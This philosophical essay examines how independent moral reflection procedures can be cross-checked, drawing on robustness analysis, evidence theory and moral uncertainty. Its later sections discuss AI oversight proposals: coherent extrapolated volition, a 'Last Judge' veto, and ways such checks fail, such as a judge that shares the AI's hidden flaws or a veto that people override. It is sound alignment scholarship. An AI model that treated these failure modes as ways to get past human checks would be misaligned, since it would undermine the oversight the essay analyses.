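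The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea from models to measurements and experiments. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* repeats Wimsatt's calculation that if n methods independently mislead us, each with probability p, the probability that they all do is pⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows.

In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Orzack and Sober (1993) objected that agreement guarantees a true result only if at least one of the models is true. Levins had recommended the method for models that are all false, and false models can easily agree on a false result. Orzack and Sober also pointed out that models with a common core aren't independent, so Wimsatt's calculation doesn't apply to them. Likewise, if A, B and C all assume that a larger total of happiness is always better, they will all lead to approval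 of the happy life, whether or not that assumption is true.

In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) replied that Orzack and Sober had misunderstood the purpose of varying the models. The models share a core and differ in their other parts. If the core implies the result in combination with every admissible version of those parts, then the core implies it by itself. If the models cover only some of the admissible versions, agreement still makes it more likely that the core is responsible for the result. But the result is well supported only if observation also gives good grounds for believing the core. Weisberg similarly describes the outcome as a conditional claim that, other things being equal, the result holds if the core does.

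By this reasoning, agreement between A, B and C supports the claim that *if* their shared assumptions are sound, adding a happy life makes the world better. It also suggests that the answer doesn't depend on whether an individual or an assembly does the reflecting. But nobody can observe whether human moral intuitions are accurate in the way that a biologist can count predators and prey. According to *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, high confidence in a robust result requires showing that it doesn't depend on any of the models' false assumptions. Rates of agreement can't show this, because they would stay the same if a shared flaw reversed every procedure's answers.

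### Whether varied evidence always confirms more

Many philosophers accept the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found counterexamples using a simple model. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau 2013) presents a version of the model in which a reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one answers yes with a fixed probability whatever the truth is.

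Suppose a hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%, each source has a 10% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source answers yes 20% of the time. One yes raises the probability of the hypothesis to 61%. A second yes raises it to 71% if it comes from a separate source, but to 79% if it comes from the *same* source. The repeated yes raises it more because an unreliable source would answer yes twice only 4% of the time, so two yeses raise the chance that the source is reliable from 10% to 58%. In general, a second yes from the same source raises the probability more than one from a separate source whenever (1 − a)(1 − r) exceeds 0.5, where r is the chance that a source is reliable and a is the chance that an unreliable one answers yes.

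Claveau replies that unreliable sources in science seldom answer at random. An economist who computes a correlation twice with the same data and software will get the same number twice, however misleading it is. Claveau therefore models an unreliable source as having a fixed bias towards yes or no. A second report from the same source then always matches the first and adds no evidence. With the same figures, the probability stays at 61% after two reports from one source and reaches 71% after reports from two sources. In this model, matching reports from two fully independent sources always give stronger confirmation than two reports from one source.

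Both models describe a way a reflection procedure can fail. B resembles the dice if its answer depends on the order in which its reasoner meets the arguments. Consistent answers across repeat runs are evidence against this fault. A mistaken principle in B's specification is a fixed bias, and even a hundred repeat runs would reproduce it.

Separate procedures are usually only partly independent, as two physics experiments were. In 2011 the OPERA group reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Another group, ICARUS, measured neutrinos from the same beam with a different detector. ICARUS could therefore expose a fault in OPERA's detector, which turned out to be the cause, but a fault in the beam might have misled both groups.

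When Claveau extended the model to partial independence, more independence weakened the confirmation in about 2% of the range of values the model allows, and only when sources had less than an 18% chance of being reliable. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, found two kinds of inconsistency in Claveau's measure of partial independence. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, had already shown that the thesis fails in more circumstances than earlier results suggested, and can fail however likely the sources are to be unreliable. Designers of a cross-check therefore can't assume that more variety is always better, and need to know what a particular variation is supposed to achieve.

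### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach offers a way to decide. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. The grains came from one plant with unusually large, cylindrical pollen, so he tried pollen of other shapes, which also moved. The motion might have come from some sexual drive or vital force in pollen, so he tried powdered minerals, and they moved too. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. The physicist Jean Perrin eventually concluded that the motion had to come from within the liquid, as Einstein's theory of colliding molecules implied.

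Brown's experiments were not independent in the sense that Wimsatt's calculation requires. They shared most of their equipment and could have failed for many of the same reasons. Schupbach argues that they counted as different because each could rule out a rival explanation of the results so far. A new method passes this test if it meets two conditions:

- if the favoured explanation is right, the new method should almost certainly give the same result as before;
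- if the rival is right, the new method should almost certainly give a different one.

The more plausible a rival explanation was, the more it helps to rule it out. Suppose A and B both approve of the happy life, and investigators think it 50% likely that they agree because the answer is right, 30% likely that they agree because of a particular shared bias, and 20% likely that they agree for some other reason. The investigators add a procedure that would answer no if the bias were responsible, and it answers yes. If all the remaining explanations predicted a yes, the probability of the first explanation rises to 50/70, or 71%. If the bias had been only 3% likely and other reasons 47% likely, the same result would have raised it only to 52%.

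Many agreeing results can be worthless if none of them could have ruled out the relevant rival explanation. Schupbach cites the mesosome, a bag-shaped structure that biologists saw in early electron micrographs of bacteria. It appeared when they prepared their samples in some ways but not in others, so they concluded that the preparation had produced it. More micrographs of samples prepared in the original way would only have reinforced the mistake.

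By Schupbach's test, the assembly in procedure C is a useful addition if investigators suspect that A and B agree because each relies on a solitary reasoner. It doesn't help test the suspicion that all human reasoners share a bias. Investigators therefore have to identify each layer that A, B and C share and ask what variation could reveal a flaw in it.

### Wording, facts, machinery and culture

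The wording of the questions is the easiest part to change. To compare their answers, the teams have to agree on it, so any bias in the wording affects all of them. Asking whether a happy life "makes the world better" may encourage people to picture two worlds side by side and choose the fuller one. The teams could also ask whether, if the couple decided against having the child, the world would be worse than it might have been. The two questions should have the same answer, so different answers would suggest that the wording had influenced the first result. Rewording won't expose an assumption that every version shares, such as the idea that whole worlds can be ranked.

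Factual premises are also fairly easy to test. They hardly matter to the happy-life question, where the child is stipulated to be happy, but they could decide a question such as whether people should farm fish. If all three teams rely on the same research into whether fish feel pain, each could rerun its procedure with the opposite premise. If the answers change, the agreement is no more secure than that research. Factual premises are the layer most like Levins's biological core, because scientists can investigate them directly. Premises that nobody thought to write down are harder to test.

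The tools used to run the procedures are harder to replace. If all three teams use AI models to estimate what their reasoners would conclude, choosing different developers may not help much, since models from different developers still share many errors. Having people carry out the specifications without AI would be a stronger test. That is possible for B and expensive for C, but nobody can take in all the facts that A requires. For A, the team could give people and models the same limited file of evidence and compare their conclusions. If they differed on this smaller task, the models' agreement on the full one would be less trustworthy.

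The designers' culture is a likely source of shared error. Hayward (2017), in *Non-Naturalist Moral Realism and the Limits of Rational Reflection*, argues that societies tend to adopt moral principles that benefit the parties involved, and that these vary enormously with circumstances. Anyone who isn't an extreme relativist must therefore think that some societies have ended up with false principles, and there is no obvious reason to think one's own is an exception. A commission could easily recruit teams from several traditions, but distance alone is a poor guide to whether their assumptions differ, because philosophers on different continents may have learned ethics from the same books. If investigators suspect that A, B and C agree because their designers all treat happiness as a quantity to be added up, they need a team that doesn't, wherever it is based.

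### Intuitions that everyone shares

All three procedures start from human intuitions. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection shaped those intuitions for reasons that had nothing to do with moral truth. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that if moral truths are independent of us, this means most of our moral judgments are probably false. Reflection wouldn't help, because it uses some of these judgments to assess others, which Street compared to "sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools". On this view, the three procedures could agree and still be wrong, because they all start from the same distorted intuitions.

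Hayward thinks Street's argument proves too much. Evolution can explain how people came to have some true moral beliefs, as long as morality has something to do with altruism and cooperation. This explanation assumes that our moral beliefs are roughly right, just as evolutionary explanations of why we can trust our eyes assume that the world is roughly as it looks. Anyone who rejects both assumptions would have to doubt nearly everything, including the theory of evolution.

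Hayward defends the more modest conclusion that our starting judgments are probably a mixture of truth and error. Evolution would also have favoured nepotism over concern for global justice, and many of our ancestors did accept nepotism as legitimate, so the same processes have produced moral errors before.

This version is more useful in a cross-check because it identifies specific possible sources of error. Evolution presumably favoured warm feelings about having children, which might explain why A, B and C all approve of the happy life. To test this, the teams could replace the child with a happy creature that no human would want to raise, such as an intelligent spider on a distant planet. If parental feeling produced the original answer, the procedures should now be less favourable. If they still approve, that explanation becomes much less plausible.

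The method works only for biases that someone already suspects. A general test would need reasoners whose intuitions had a different origin, and none are available. People everywhere share most of their evolutionary history, and an AI system trained on human writing would learn many of the same intuitions. Even an alien philosopher might not be different enough, since any species that evolved by natural selection could tend to favour its own relatives.

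How much this matters depends on what values are. Debunking arguments mainly target moral realism on which moral truths are independent of us and have no causal effects. Philosophers disagree about whether the arguments extend to other views. If what is valuable for Anna is whatever she would value after sound reflection, the evolutionary origin of her feelings doesn't by itself make them mistaken.

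### The belief that reflection improves values

A, B and C also share the assumption that values improve as people gain information and make their views more coherent. Hayward questions whether coherence improves them. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, but most moral conflicts are practical, such as when someone has a duty to keep a promise and a duty to help a stranger but can't do both. If moral truths are independent facts, Hayward sees no reason why they should be simple or free of such conflicts. A procedure that selects for simple, coherent theories might then discard true judgments because they don't fit, and three such procedures might discard the same ones. Hayward adds that if people think coherence makes their moral views better anyway, perhaps they aren't seeking independent truth.

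A fourth team could easily write a procedure that lets its reasoner keep conflicting principles. If that procedure also approved of the happy life, the pursuit of coherence would be a poor explanation of the other three answers. Disagreement would be much harder to interpret. People who trust coherence would say the fourth procedure had stopped too early, while people who distrust it would say the others had discarded something true. The new procedure meets Schupbach's first condition only if it would probably find the right answer, which is what the two sides dispute.

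More information might not help if it leads every reasoner to the same error. Carlsmith imagines an idea that is in some sense wrong, yet takes over every version of a person on the way to full information, whatever they do to avoid it. A's reasoner would meet the idea while learning all the facts. B's might meet it among the background arguments, and the members of C might pass it on to one another. All three procedures would then give the same answer, and everyone in them would sincerely endorse it. Giving the reasoners different starting judgments wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would all still meet the idea.

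Carlsmith suggests that one idea might capture every fully informed mind, but only as an exotic possibility, and gives a reason to doubt it. On a view associated with David Hume, no amount of information determines what a mind must want, so it would be odd if every such mind were captured by the same idea. Idealizing subjectivism may not even allow for such a hazard, since it is unclear in what sense an idea that captures every idealized self could be wrong.

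A team can look for a hazard of this kind by withholding information. Suppose the team divides all knowledge into ten parts and runs procedure A ten times, leaving out a different part each time. If the dangerous idea depends on one part, nine runs will give one answer and the run without that part may give another. The team would then know which part to examine, but the pattern would be the same if that part contained a genuine insight. If any sufficiently long reflection leads to the idea, all ten runs will agree and the test won't detect it.

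### Rival moral theories with the same verdicts

Derek Parfit provided the best-known example of convergence in ethics. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of three rival traditions agree about which acts are wrong. Each version has its own test for moral principles:

- Kantian: everyone could rationally will that people accept the principle;
- rule consequentialist: things would go best if everyone accepted it;
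- contractualist: nobody could reasonably reject it.

Parfit claimed that everyone has strong reasons to want whatever is best from an impartial point of view, and that no other reasons decisively outweigh these. He inferred that the principles everyone could rationally will are the ones that would make things go best. He also thought it highly likely that nobody could reasonably reject these principles. Parfit concluded that the three schools were "climbing the same mountain on different sides". He meant this to answer critics who take moral disagreement as evidence that there is no moral truth.

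In the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2018), Marius Baumann accepts the convergence for the sake of argument and asks what it would prove. The theories would still give different reasons why an act is wrong. A consequentialist would say that lying to your parents is wrong because things would go worse if everyone accepted a principle that allowed it, while a contractualist would say it is wrong because someone could reasonably reject that principle. This resembles what philosophers of science call underdetermination, where incompatible theories account for exactly the same evidence. They have traditionally used underdetermination to argue against realism, because the evidence can't show which theory is true. Baumann argues that Parfit's result could likewise count against moral realism.

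This objection is more damaging to Parfit than to a cross-check. A society that only wants to know whether to permit something can act on a shared verdict without settling the reasons for it. The reasons matter when theories agree only on the cases on a particular list. For example, total and average views of wellbeing agree on every question that holds the population fixed, but can disagree when it changes. Baumann has in mind theories that agree about every past, present and future act, so adding more actual cases to the list would not separate them.

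It is also doubtful that Parfit's three theories count as separate procedures, because he revised each one himself, looking for its best version. As Baumann notes, defenders of all three traditions have complained that Parfit misrepresented their view and reached agreement only through a hidden bias towards one of the other frameworks. In a cross-check, separate teams fix their specifications in advance to prevent such bias. In Schupbach's terms, the obvious rival explanation is that Parfit's own claim about impartial reasons produced the agreement. To rule it out, Kantians and contractualists who reject that claim would have to develop their theories without him and still reach the same principles.

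### Agreement from opposed starting points

Agreement between reasoners who started from different views would be impressive, because a bias found in only one starting point can't easily explain it. Suppose investigators suspect that reflection procedures mostly return whatever their reasoners believed at the outset. If that is true, a reasoner who began by leaning towards no has, say, a 5% chance of ending at yes. If yes is right and the procedure works, the chance might be 80%, which makes a yes from this reasoner 16 times as likely. A reasoner who leaned towards yes from the start would probably end there in either case, so their answer is hardly evidence.

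Schupbach's account has trouble with this kind of agreement when the starting points contradict each other. Harris (2025) points out in *Robustness Reexamined* that, for scientific models, the favoured explanation has to be that the result is true and that all the models are good enough to detect it. If the models make incompatible assumptions, perhaps at most one of them is good enough, which would rule out that explanation.

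Harris argues that agreement can still count in such cases. A detective, for example, might question people in a room where exactly one person witnessed a murder and the others can only guess. The more people name the same suspect, the more likely it is that the witness is among them. Suppose there are ten people and five equally likely suspects, and those who didn't see the crime guess at random. If the first person names a particular suspect, the probability that this suspect is guilty rises from 20% to 28%. If the first five all name that suspect, it reaches 60%, and if the first nine do, it reaches 92%.

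In Harris's second room, either everyone saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer, so the answers after the first add no evidence.

Agreement between reflection procedures built on rival moral theories can be evidence that their shared conclusion is true if one of the theories is right and the designers didn't influence one another. That is a substantial assumption. As Orzack and Sober point out, agreement guarantees truth only if at least one model is true. The procedures may also agree because something in their common method would produce the same answer from any starting point. In Freivogel's simulations, for instance, reasoners who put a heavy weight on systematicity reached compatible views more often, whether or not those views were true. Agreement from opposed starting points is therefore good evidence against a bias in the intuitions that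 only one side began with, but it doesn't rule out a bias in the shared method or in an intuition that neither side thought to question.

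## What to do when the procedures disagree

Suppose the fully informed individual reliably concludes that adding a happy life makes the world better, and the reasoner seeking reflective equilibrium reliably concludes that it doesn't. Before anyone decides how to respond, investigators need to find out which difference between the two procedures' specifications produced the disagreement, because a mistake calls for a different response from a reasonable difference in design.

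### Finding the source of the divergence

Investigators can exchange parts of the two procedures, much as a mechanic might swap parts between a car that starts and one that doesn't. In this example, A and B differ in four parts:

- **Starting values:** A's person begins by thinking that happiness is good wherever it occurs. B's reasoner begins by thinking that people should help those who already exist.
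- **Order of arguments:** A's person begins by picturing the child's life. B's reasoner begins with the principle that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone who would exist anyway.
- **Rule for combining views:** A's person weighs all the considerations against one another. B's reasoner looks for principles that fit their judgments.
- **Stopping point:** A's person stops after considering every known objection. B's reasoner stops as soon as their views fit together.

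The investigators exchange one part at a time, in both directions, and leave everything else alone. This gives eight new procedures, which might produce these answers:

| Part exchanged | A with B's part | B with A's part |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | Yes | No |
| Order of arguments | Yes | Yes |
| Rule for combining views | Yes | No |
| Stopping point | Yes | Yes |

Putting any single part of B into A leaves A's answer unchanged, so investigators who tried only that direction would find no cause. But B's answer changes to yes if its reasoner meets the arguments in A's order or continues to A's stopping point. B's original answer therefore seems to depend on the reasoner both meeting the principle early and stopping soon afterwards. The investigators can test this by giving A both B's order and B's stopping point and seeing whether its answer becomes no. They could run all 16 combinations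 of the four parts, including A and B themselves, but ten parts would give 1,024.

The record of B's longer run might show what changed the reasoner's mind. For example, the reasoner may have considered a child who would suffer throughout life. B's principle implies that the world would be no better without this child, because the child's absence benefits nobody who would exist anyway. The reasoner may have found this unacceptable and abandoned the principle. In that case, stopping the original run before it reached this objection looks like a pitfall that more care would have avoided. The diagnosis would be less clear if the reasoner had narrowed the principle to cover only happy lives and kept the original answer.

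If swapping the procedures' rules for combining views had removed the disagreement instead, the cause would look more like a judgment call, similar to the choice of weights that reversed the verdict of Freivogel's trolley reasoner.

Swapping parts between the procedures identifies the part that causes the disagreement, but not which version of that part is better. Some parts can't be swapped, such as an assembly's voting rule, which is useless to a solitary reasoner. Because neither team designed the combined procedures, they may also fail in ways that the originals wouldn't, so the investigators should run each combination several times and read its reasoning as well as its answer.

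### Repair, criticism and majority voting

If B's designers agree that their reasoner stopped too early, they can correct the stopping point. They should then rerun the procedure on all 100 questions, because the correction could change other answers, including some on which A and B had agreed. This response assumes that people can recognise a fault by standards they would have accepted before they saw the answers. It fails if they find fault with B mainly because they prefer A's conclusion. One precaution is to show investigators the two stopping rules without revealing which one led to yes.

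A team may overlook faults in its own work, so the teams could also criticize each other's. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) analyzed a similar choice between searching a program twice with one method and searching it once with each of two methods. Say A's team misses 90% of one kind of fault and 10% of another, equally common kind, so it misses half of all faults. Two searches by this team miss 41% of faults, the average of 0.9² and 0.1². They would miss 25% if the searches were independent, but most of the faults that escape the first search are ones the team is bad at finding. If B's team has the opposite strengths, one search by each team misses 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. Littlewood and colleagues thought engineers were more likely to benefit from combining different ways of finding faults than from combining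 separately written programs.

Mutual criticism depends on reasoners being able to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one. If they can't, A and B may come to agree only because one side argues more persuasively. The critics could reduce this risk by describing faults without disclosing their own procedure's answer. B's team would then learn what its principle implies about the suffering child, but not that A's answer was yes.

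A majority vote doesn't require a diagnosis. If procedure C, the deliberating assembly, also approves of the happy life, the society's answer is yes. This assumes that the procedures are usually right and that their errors are largely independent, but several procedures can be wrong together on a hard question. The result also depends on how many versions of each procedure get a vote. A commission could secure a majority for B by paying two more teams to write slight variations of it.

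Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe the reverse problem. Someone has 90% confidence in utilitarianism, split evenly among ten versions, and 10% confidence in egoism. If they followed the single most likely theory, they would choose egoism, because each version of utilitarianism has only 9%.

Majorities can also be inconsistent when there are more than two options. Suppose A ranks three population policies in the order X, Y, Z, while B ranks them Y, Z, X and C ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three procedures then rank X above Y, two rank Y above Z, and two rank Z above X, so whichever policy the society chooses, a majority ranks another one higher.

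### Bargaining between procedures

Newberry and Ord develop an idea of Nick Bostrom's for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Such a person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the probability they assign it. A society could likewise give each reflection procedure seats according to how much it trusts that procedure.

The delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. Even a large majority therefore has a reason to offer minorities a compromise. Because the delegates are imaginary, Newberry and Ord can deceive them about the voting rule. The option with the most votes actually wins, which avoids the risk of choosing something that almost nobody supports.

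The parliament can still produce inconsistent majorities. Considering every decision together would help, because A's delegates could concede something they care little about in return for support on the happy life. But a parliament that settled everything at once would be too complicated to give much practical guidance.

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) uses a market instead of a parliament. Each theory owns a share of the person's money and may trade with the others. In one example, Jane wants to give away her savings and is equally torn between two views. Total utilitarianism favours a fertility programme that would lead to two more births, while anti-natalism favours a contraception programme that would prevent two pregnancies. If Jane divides her money equally between the programmes, their effects cancel out. Bed nets that protect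 children from malaria have some value on both views, although they are not the first choice on either.

Let f, c and m be the shares of Jane's money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the views these scores:

Total utilitarianism = 10f − 10c + 3m

Anti-natalism = −10f + 10c + 3m

Without a deal, half the money goes to each view's favourite programme and both views score 0. The Nash bargaining solution selects the deal that maximises the product of the two views' gains. Here the product is 9m² − 100(f − c)², which is highest when all the money goes to nets and each view scores 3. Multiplying one view's scores by ten would multiply every product by ten and leave the choice unchanged, so a view can't gain influence by having its stakes scored higher.

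A and B disagree less sharply than Jane's two views do. B concludes only that another happy life makes the world no better, so B might score both programmes at 0 and still value the nets at 3. Moving money from fertility to nets would then always help B's side and hurt A's, so the two sides would have nothing to trade. Each side would keep its half, and the society would spend equally on fertility and nets.

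Bargaining treats both positions as legitimate. If B's conclusion came from stopping too early, bargaining would allocate half of the money based on a mistake. A bargain also settles only what to do, and some decisions, such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley, can't be split.

The outcome also depends on what happens if negotiations fail. According to a note added to Arbital in 2023, a randomly chosen participant would then decide everything in Bostrom's original version. The note credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a danger in this rule. Suppose 1% of participants sincerely want to create a hell that is 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. If a good future is worth 1, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to everyone else, so they would concede almost everything to avoid it. One badly designed procedure with extreme preferences could extract the same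 concessions from the others.

### Acting only on agreement

A more cautious society could act only on conclusions that every procedure supports. Coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal for an AI to act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, includes a detailed rule of this kind. Yudkowsky identified three things that make an extrapolated wish a weaker basis for action:

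- **Spread** is unpredictability, as when you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the wish to you as you are now. At a short distance you would readily agree with it, while at a long distance you would find it incomprehensible.

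People's extrapolated wishes cohere when many of them strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and no strong disagreement counters them. A strong, clear preference among 10% of people might counter a weak, muddled one among 60%, so the rule is not a simple head count. Yudkowsky also wanted blocking an action to be easier than starting one. For example, there might be an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That may not justify encouraging people to eat more of it now, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecake.

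Where extrapolated wishes don't cohere, the AI leaves people's options open. In Arbital's example, it would prevent a machine from turning people into paperclips but would not interfere with their choice of pizza toppings. A participant in the online discussion *CEV* objected that coherence gets harder the further one extrapolates, and suggested first finding what humanity agrees on and then extrapolating only that. Reversing the two steps in this way could give a different result.

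A cross-check should count coherent extrapolated volition as one procedure, however many people it includes, because a single flaw in the method can affect everyone's extrapolated wish. Suppose the right answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, and the method has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that makes everyone's extrapolated wish a yes. Without the flaw, everyone reaches the right answer. A unanimous yes is then about 91% likely to be right, whether the method extrapolates a hundred people or eight billion. If a second method, with its own independent 10% chance of such a flaw, also gives a yes, the probability rises to about 99%.

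Requiring unanimity gives each procedure a veto. If each procedure independently rejects 10% of good proposals by mistake, a good proposal gets past three procedures 73% of the time but past ten only 35% of the time. In return, unanimity protects against bad proposals. If each of three procedures independently accepts 10% of bad proposals by mistake, all three accept only one in 1,000.

Yudkowsky came to see a similar drawback in the coherence rule. Later in the same essay, he treated the rule as optional because he worried that a starting procedure that demanded "unrealistic unanimity" would be too hard to replace with a better one.

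Adding a badly designed procedure can make disagreement a much less useful sign of error. Three procedures that each err independently on 10% of yes-or-no questions will disagree on 27% of them. Suppose the society adds a fourth, whose designers have misread "makes the world better" as "makes the couple better off". Its answers may be right for that question, but they match the others' only half the time. The procedures now disagree on 63.5% of questions, and in nearly all the additional cases the original three are right. The organisers could prevent this by first trying the new procedure on easy questions where the couple's interests clearly conflict with everyone else's.

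### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky's Last Judge would hold one more veto, with the power to approve or reject the predicted outcome but not revise it. Yudkowsky says the programmers may be able to stop the process but not steer it.

Arbital explains the restriction by imagining that the ancient Greeks had built such a system. Looking at its output, they would have been horrified by the lack of glorious deaths in combat and tempted to change the output, but if they had refused to look, an unnoticed fault might have turned their world into paperclips. A yes-or-no verdict lets someone stop a disaster while giving them little power to shape the future to their taste. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the verdict is no, so that no other information reaches the programmers.

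The judge adds little protection if they share the mistakes of the procedure under review. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a post on LessWrong, considers giving the veto to an extrapolated person instead of an ordinary one. The extrapolation might rest on the same hidden assumption as the AI's goal, and so produce a judge who can't see what is wrong with that goal.

Even a judge who understands the problem may not act on it. In the post's main example, programmers try to extrapolate a man called Steve but misunderstand what a human mind is. The resulting being knows it doesn't derive from a human and feels uncomfortable about vetoing a human project, so it approves a plan it dislikes. Steve doesn't object either, because he doesn't understand the plan well enough to see the danger.

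People can also override a veto. If the judge keeps refusing while a rival is about to launch something worse, a sensible team may conclude that the judge is faulty and disable it.

Arbital proposes another kind of second opinion. The system would extrapolate everyone's wishes, then approve or reject the result according to the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. If the result was rejected, the system would try again without the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would disregard everyone else if given unchecked power. If the second result was also rejected, the system would shut down. The check uses a different group's wishes, but a flaw in the extrapolation method could affect both extrapolations.

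### Waiting

A society that can't resolve a disagreement may be able to postpone the decision. Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to do this when spread and muddle grew too large. It would leave the problem pending rather than guess, and would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

Waiting makes sense if better arguments or procedures are likely to appear and the delay would do little harm. A society could postpone a plan to settle a trillion people on other planets while it investigates why A and B disagree, since it could probably still carry out the plan later. The couple deciding whether to have a child have less time, and waiting too long amounts to deciding against it. Acting only when the procedures agree has the same limitation, because it leaves the present arrangement in place even if no procedure supports it.

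### Repair makes agreement less informative

Once investigators have adjusted A and B to agree, the agreement is no longer independent evidence. Suppose each procedure errs on ten of 100 questions, and their errors are independent. On average, they disagree on 18 questions and are both wrong on one. The investigators resolve each disagreement by changing one procedure's answer to match the other's. If they keep the right answer only half the time, A and B share ten errors. Neither is more accurate, but their disagreement rate has fallen from 18% to zero. If the investigators keep the right answer 80% of the time, the procedures share about 4.6 errors. Both have improved, but comparing them will not reveal any of the remaining errors.

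Repeated attempts increase the risk of accepting a flawed design. If each flawed version has an independent 20% chance of passing inspection, the chance that at least one passes is 49% with three versions and 93% with 12. Arbital warns that if a project needed a dozen tries to define coherent extrapolated volition, the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

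Yudkowsky would allow the programmers at least three tries at defining what humanity wants. Choosing among three options gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, whereas choosing among 16 would give them four. He considered it gerrymandering to search acceptable designs for one that suited the programmers especially well. The search had to be small, look only for coherence, and stop at a satisfactory result instead of seeking the best one. The definitions also must not force agreement where none exists, and a Last Judge has to check the answer. These limits restrict the programmers' influence, but coherence is still weaker evidence when they have searched for a definition that produces it.

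The remedy is to keep a third procedure in reserve. Another team writes a separate specification and seals it before anyone runs A or B, and nobody runs the reserve procedure until the investigators have finished repairing the other two. Suppose A and B still share ten errors on 100 questions after repair, and the reserve errs on 10% of questions, independently of them. On average, it will answer nine of those ten questions correctly and get nine of the other 90 wrong, so half of its 18 disagreements will reveal a real mistake in A and B.

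The reserve works only once, because if the investigators change A and B in response to its answers, its later agreement with them is no longer independent evidence. Keeping half of its answers secret would help only partly. A repair that made A and B reason more like the reserve would also increase their agreement on the secret half, whether or not the reserve was right. Several rounds of repair would therefore need several reserves, each from a team that knew nothing about the earlier disputes. This would be expensive, and such teams might be hard to find after a public argument about the happy life.

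### Who checks the repair

To call B's stopping point a mistake, investigators need some view of how people ought to reflect. They too have starting values, meet arguments in a particular order and stop at some point, so they are in effect following another reflection procedure, probably an unwritten one. If A and B needed checking, the investigators seem to need it too, as do the people who check them.

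Carlsmith ran into this regress when he tried to define what is valuable for a person. One candidate was whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, provided that another ten copies had spent a thousand years checking each step and endorsed it. Carlsmith wonders why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of checkers, and he compares the exercise to a game of naming the largest number. No copy can ever take a step, because another checker could always be added.

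The regress is a serious problem for anyone who wants a process whose output is correct by definition. Carlsmith distinguishes that aim from the practical aim of finding a process better than the available alternatives. The investigators have the practical aim, so their check only needs to improve on acting without it. Yudkowsky's safety rule is similar in that you don't trust anything until you see that it works better than you do. Before starting an AI irrevocably, Yudkowsky wanted evidence that it was significantly better than its programmers at checking whether such an AI worked sensibly.

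In the example with 18 disagreements, choosing at random which answer to keep leaves A and B with ten shared errors on average. If investigators keep the right answer 65% of the time, 7.3 errors remain. A second panel might reduce this to 6, and a third panel to 5.8. The society can reasonably stop when another panel would cost more than it was likely to save, even though nobody has proved that the last panel was right.

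The reply fails if the investigators do worse than chance. If they favour familiar conclusions and keep the right answer only 40% of the time, they would leave 11.8 shared errors, and the society would have done better to repair nothing. Without an answer key, nobody can measure their success on real disputes, but the organisers could plant known flaws in copies of A and B, such as a stopping point that comes too early, and see how often the investigators find them. This would test only for flaws the organisers could think of, and investigators who noticed that a reasoner had stopped too early might still miss a mistaken assumption they shared with it.
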